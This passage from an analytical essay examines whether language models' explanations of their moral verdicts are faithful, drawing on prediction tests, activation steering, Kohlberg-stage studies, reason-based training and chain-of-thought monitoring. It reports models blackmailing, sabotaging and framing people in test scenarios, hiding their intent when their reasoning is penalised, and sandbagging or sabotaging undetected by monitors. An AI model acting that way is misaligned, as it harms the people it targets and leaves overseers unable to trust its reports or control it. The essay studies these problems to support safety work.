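The phase without the explanation is essential because observers can often guess the answer. Suppose one merger customer now agrees only under pressure from their family. Most people would expect the verdict to change, and most explanations would seem to imply that it would. If observers predict 75% of such answers correctly without explanations and 78% with them, the explanations have added three percentage points. If accuracy falls to 70% with explanations, the explanations are misleading. Machidon and colleagues' toll-booth item would make a good changed case if the car were borrowed instead of stolen.

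*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs the two phases with both human users and model judges, and uses the gain to measure how useful explanations are. It describes the test as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model. An explanation can therefore fail the test because it is false or because the reader can't work out what follows from it.

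Researchers have reached opposite conclusions with this method. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers help observers predict those answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two Qwen models, one small and one very large, did not help any of five observer models, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weak observers predict answers but made the strong ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their answers, and these claims were often wrong. The researchers suggest the studies may disagree because they used different tasks.

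The split between weak and strong observers complicates tests of value models on human readers. An explanation may help a weak observer even if it only spells out what a strong observer would already have guessed. If human judges predict a model's verdicts better after reading its reasons, the improvement could reflect how little they knew before, and the reasons might still contain false claims that would mislead a better-informed judge.

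Even in the positive case, the gain shrank as the changed case moved further from the original. The study allowed up to one, three or five differences and tested the effect of distance on only one model, Qwen3-32B. An explanation of the merger verdict should therefore be more informative about other mergers than about a less similar novel option, such as copying one person's memories into two bodies.

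### Looking for the reason inside the model

All of these tests work from the outside. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked at the internal activity of 14 open models. They used a theory from psychology that divides moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find a model's internal direction for care, they averaged its activity on scenarios about care and subtracted its average activity on the other scenarios. They then added some of that direction, v, to the model's activity, h, while it was answering:

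h′ = h + α·v

where α sets the strength of the push and may be negative. The pushes shifted the models' moral outputs in predictable ways, so the directions have a causal effect on what the models write.

This shows that a model has a concept of care that can influence its answers, but not that the concept influenced a particular verdict, or by how much. A developer might find a direction for consent in the value model and weaken it while the model judges the merger. If the output stayed "permissible" and the stated reasons still listed consent first, the developer would have good grounds to doubt them. The method requires a direction that represents the concept being tested and little else, which is harder to confirm for an idea like survival through memory, because few examples of it exist.

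### Arguments of the highest stage

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* compared models' moral justifications with their choices, using the theory of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg gave people dilemmas and sorted their reasons into six stages. In the best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz must decide whether to save his dying wife by stealing a drug he can't afford. People at stages 1 and 2 think of punishment and self-interest, those at stages 3 and 4 appeal to others' expectations and to rules and laws, and those at stages 5 and 6 appeal to abstract principles, such as rights that apply to everybody.

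The researchers gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz's and the trolley problem. They asked for a direct answer, an answer with step-by-step reasoning, or an answer in the role of a moral philosopher, and collected over 600 responses. Language models then assigned each response a stage of moral reasoning. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the responses, whereas about 20% of people are at those stages and about half are at stage 4. The average stage varied little between models, dilemmas and ways of asking. The researchers call this moral ventriloquism, meaning that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that leads people to it.

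For most of the models, reasons and choices corresponded, with an overall association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of stage 3 or 4. This mismatch was smallest in large models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek R1.

The mismatch between the model's reasons and its choices is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. One person may say that Heinz should not steal because he would go to prison, and another that he should not steal because the pharmacist has rights too. Their reasons are at opposite ends of the scale, though their choice is the same. Calling a choice "low-stage" therefore requires an extra assumption about what kind of person would make it. A model whose reasons match its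 choices perfectly may also just be good at rationalising, so a perfect match wouldn't establish that the reasons drive the choices.

The 86% is also hard to interpret. The six dilemmas are famous, and philosophers and psychologists wrote much of the commentary on them, discussing rights and principles. A model that merely imitated this writing would score at stages 5 and 6. The judge models, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3, gave similar average stages (5.42, 5.47 and 5.35), but they were trained on similar text in similar ways, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may reward principled-sounding language, that the highest stages resemble what developers train models to produce, and that people still need to check the classifications.

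The paper also overstates the models' rigidity. Its claim that models respond to six different problems in logically indistinguishable ways rests on their stages staying steady across the problems. But two stage 5 answers may weigh entirely different considerations, as an answer about a doctor's duty to tell the truth and one about a lifeboat presumably would. The paper also reports inconsistent figures for how far individual models diverge from the human pattern, giving 0.20–0.76 in one place and above 0.60 for every model in another.

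The finding on choices fits other work, though. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which studies healthcare decisions, cites two studies in which models' decisions diverge from their stated moral positions. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* proposes a better test: write new dilemmas in which the grander-sounding answer leads to the wrong act, and see which answer the models choose.

### Training on reasons the developer supplies

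If reasons can drive verdicts, training a model on good reasons might make it behave better in new cases than training it on good verdicts alone. Two sets of experiments that Anthropic published in May 2026 support this. In both, Anthropic itself supplied the reasons, chose the measures and ran the tests.

Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime in fictional scenarios that tempted them to do so. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and then measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios.

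| Training examples | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None of these | 22% |
| Similar temptations, refused | 15% |
| Similar temptations, refused with reasoning about values | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewriting step | 19% |

The first group of examples made little difference, even though the assistant behaved well in all of them and the situations were very like the test. The advice examples, in which a user faces the ethical problem and the assistant only advises, look much less like the test, but they worked with about 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the largest set of temptations. In the rewriting step, Claude revised each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude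 to have.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but their comparison isn't clean. They produced the examples with reasoning by giving Claude extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans, so the responses differed in attitude as well as in argument. Advice that hadn't been rewritten had only a small effect, even though it already discussed ethics. Behaviour may therefore have improved because the reasoning agreed closely with the constitution, not simply because the responses gave reasons.

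Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, came closer to isolating the effect of the reasons. They first trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by the value of affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by attachment to American culture. They then trained both copies on identical statements of those preferences, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Because both copies were trained on the same preference statements, the difference in new cases came from the documents.

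They used the same method against misbehaviour like that of the Claude 4 models, with documents that explained why a model should not protect itself at all costs. Training on these documents and then on examples of good behaviour reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on examples with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it only to 48% and 14%. With enough examples, however, both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero on Qwen3-32B.

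Li and colleagues also compared rules with explanations against a longer list of more detailed rules. Both improved on the bare rules, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. Qwen3-32B did this less often to begin with (6%), and the difference between the methods was small (0% with explanations and 2% with extra rules).

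The cheese experiment is directly relevant to the merger. Many principles can fit the same set of approved verdicts, and the principle a model learns determines its verdict on an option that nobody has judged. For example, a value model might learn from the same approved cases either that consent justifies a procedure or that a signed form does. This is an argument for paying attention to reasons during training.

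But Li and Kutasov and their colleagues wrote the reasons they wanted, or had a model write them to match a document they had chosen. Under the proposal to judge a model's reasons, the model writes them and people only accept or reject them. If the judges accepted a persuasive but mistaken reason, the model would probably apply it to new cases as readily as it extended a preference for affordable cheese. These experiments also don't test faithfulness. Kutasov and colleagues found that, after training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so what a model has learned to recite may still differ from what guides its behaviour.

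### Grading the chain of thought

Training can also make reasons less informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that when developers reward a model only for its outputs, training does not directly push the model to clean up its chain of thought. The chain may therefore contain things that training has removed from the outputs, such as an intention to misbehave, which can make it useful to overseers.

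In their 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's researchers tested what happens when developers also grade the chain of thought of agents that find ways to cheat at their tasks. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi quotes their conclusion that penalising unwanted thoughts may improve behaviour in the short run, but some of the misbehaviour remains and the model may learn to hide its intent. A model can avoid the penalty by cheating without mentioning it in its chain of thought. The researchers recommended against putting strong pressure of this kind on the chains of the most capable models.

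OpenAI's later paper *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that ordinary reinforcement learning, at the scale of the time, did not seem to make chains of thought much less informative. Models that thought for longer were easier to monitor, and asking follow-up questions and reading the new chains made monitoring easier still.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the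 drop in monitorability a "substantial decrease".

These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide. The company found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning in code, and it reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their chains of thought. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), some outside experts also worry about the model's design. They worry less about Astra's own legibility than that other companies will copy and extend the design until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps.

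On September 29, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they include a rule that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines came out almost four weeks after Astra and describe what developers should do, so they don't show how OpenAI trained Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment.

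### What training on endorsement would reward

Training a value model on judges' endorsement of its reasons rewards it for giving reasons that judges accept. The judges can't see what produced the verdict, so the reward is the same whether or not those reasons drove the verdict.

Suppose the phrase "voluntary service" decided 100 of a model's verdicts. Judges might endorse 10 of them if the model's stated reasons included the phrase's influence, and 80 if they gave a good argument about consent instead. Training would favour the argument about consent, both here and in cases where consent really did decide the verdict and the argument was faithful. After training, a judge would read the same argument in both kinds of case and could not tell them apart, whereas the untrained model would occasionally have revealed, if clumsily, that the phrase decided the verdict. In Wen and colleagues' experiments,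 rewarding approval made wrong answers more convincing. Here it would make unfaithful reasons more convincing, even when the verdicts were right.

A developer could reduce this by having judges read only the final statement and leaving the chain of thought ungraded. A monitor could then compare the two and flag cases in which the chain relies on the phrase but the statement cites consent. This approach follows OpenAI's advice, but rewarding persuasive statements might still shape the chain indirectly, because the chain leads to the statement. Astra's results suggest that developers can't rely on the most capable models to produce informative chains.

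Training could also reward reasons for being informative instead of convincing. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains models on the prediction test. The model is told that a simulator will read its reasoning and must predict its answer to a changed question, so it should include everything that could affect that answer. An admission about the phrase "voluntary service" would then earn a reward, because it helps the simulator. The reward doesn't depend on people liking the argument or judging the merger. But it would do nothing to make the verdicts right, and a model could earn it by adopting cruder, more predictable rules, such as approving every merger with two signatures.

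Developers could also test the model with planted cues at intervals during endorsement training and track how often its stated reasons mention them. If endorsement rose while mentions fell, that would be a clear sign that the reasons were becoming more plausible and less faithful. Developers would have to keep those cues out of the training itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to their own test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader, separate assessment, which made the remaining problems harder to detect.
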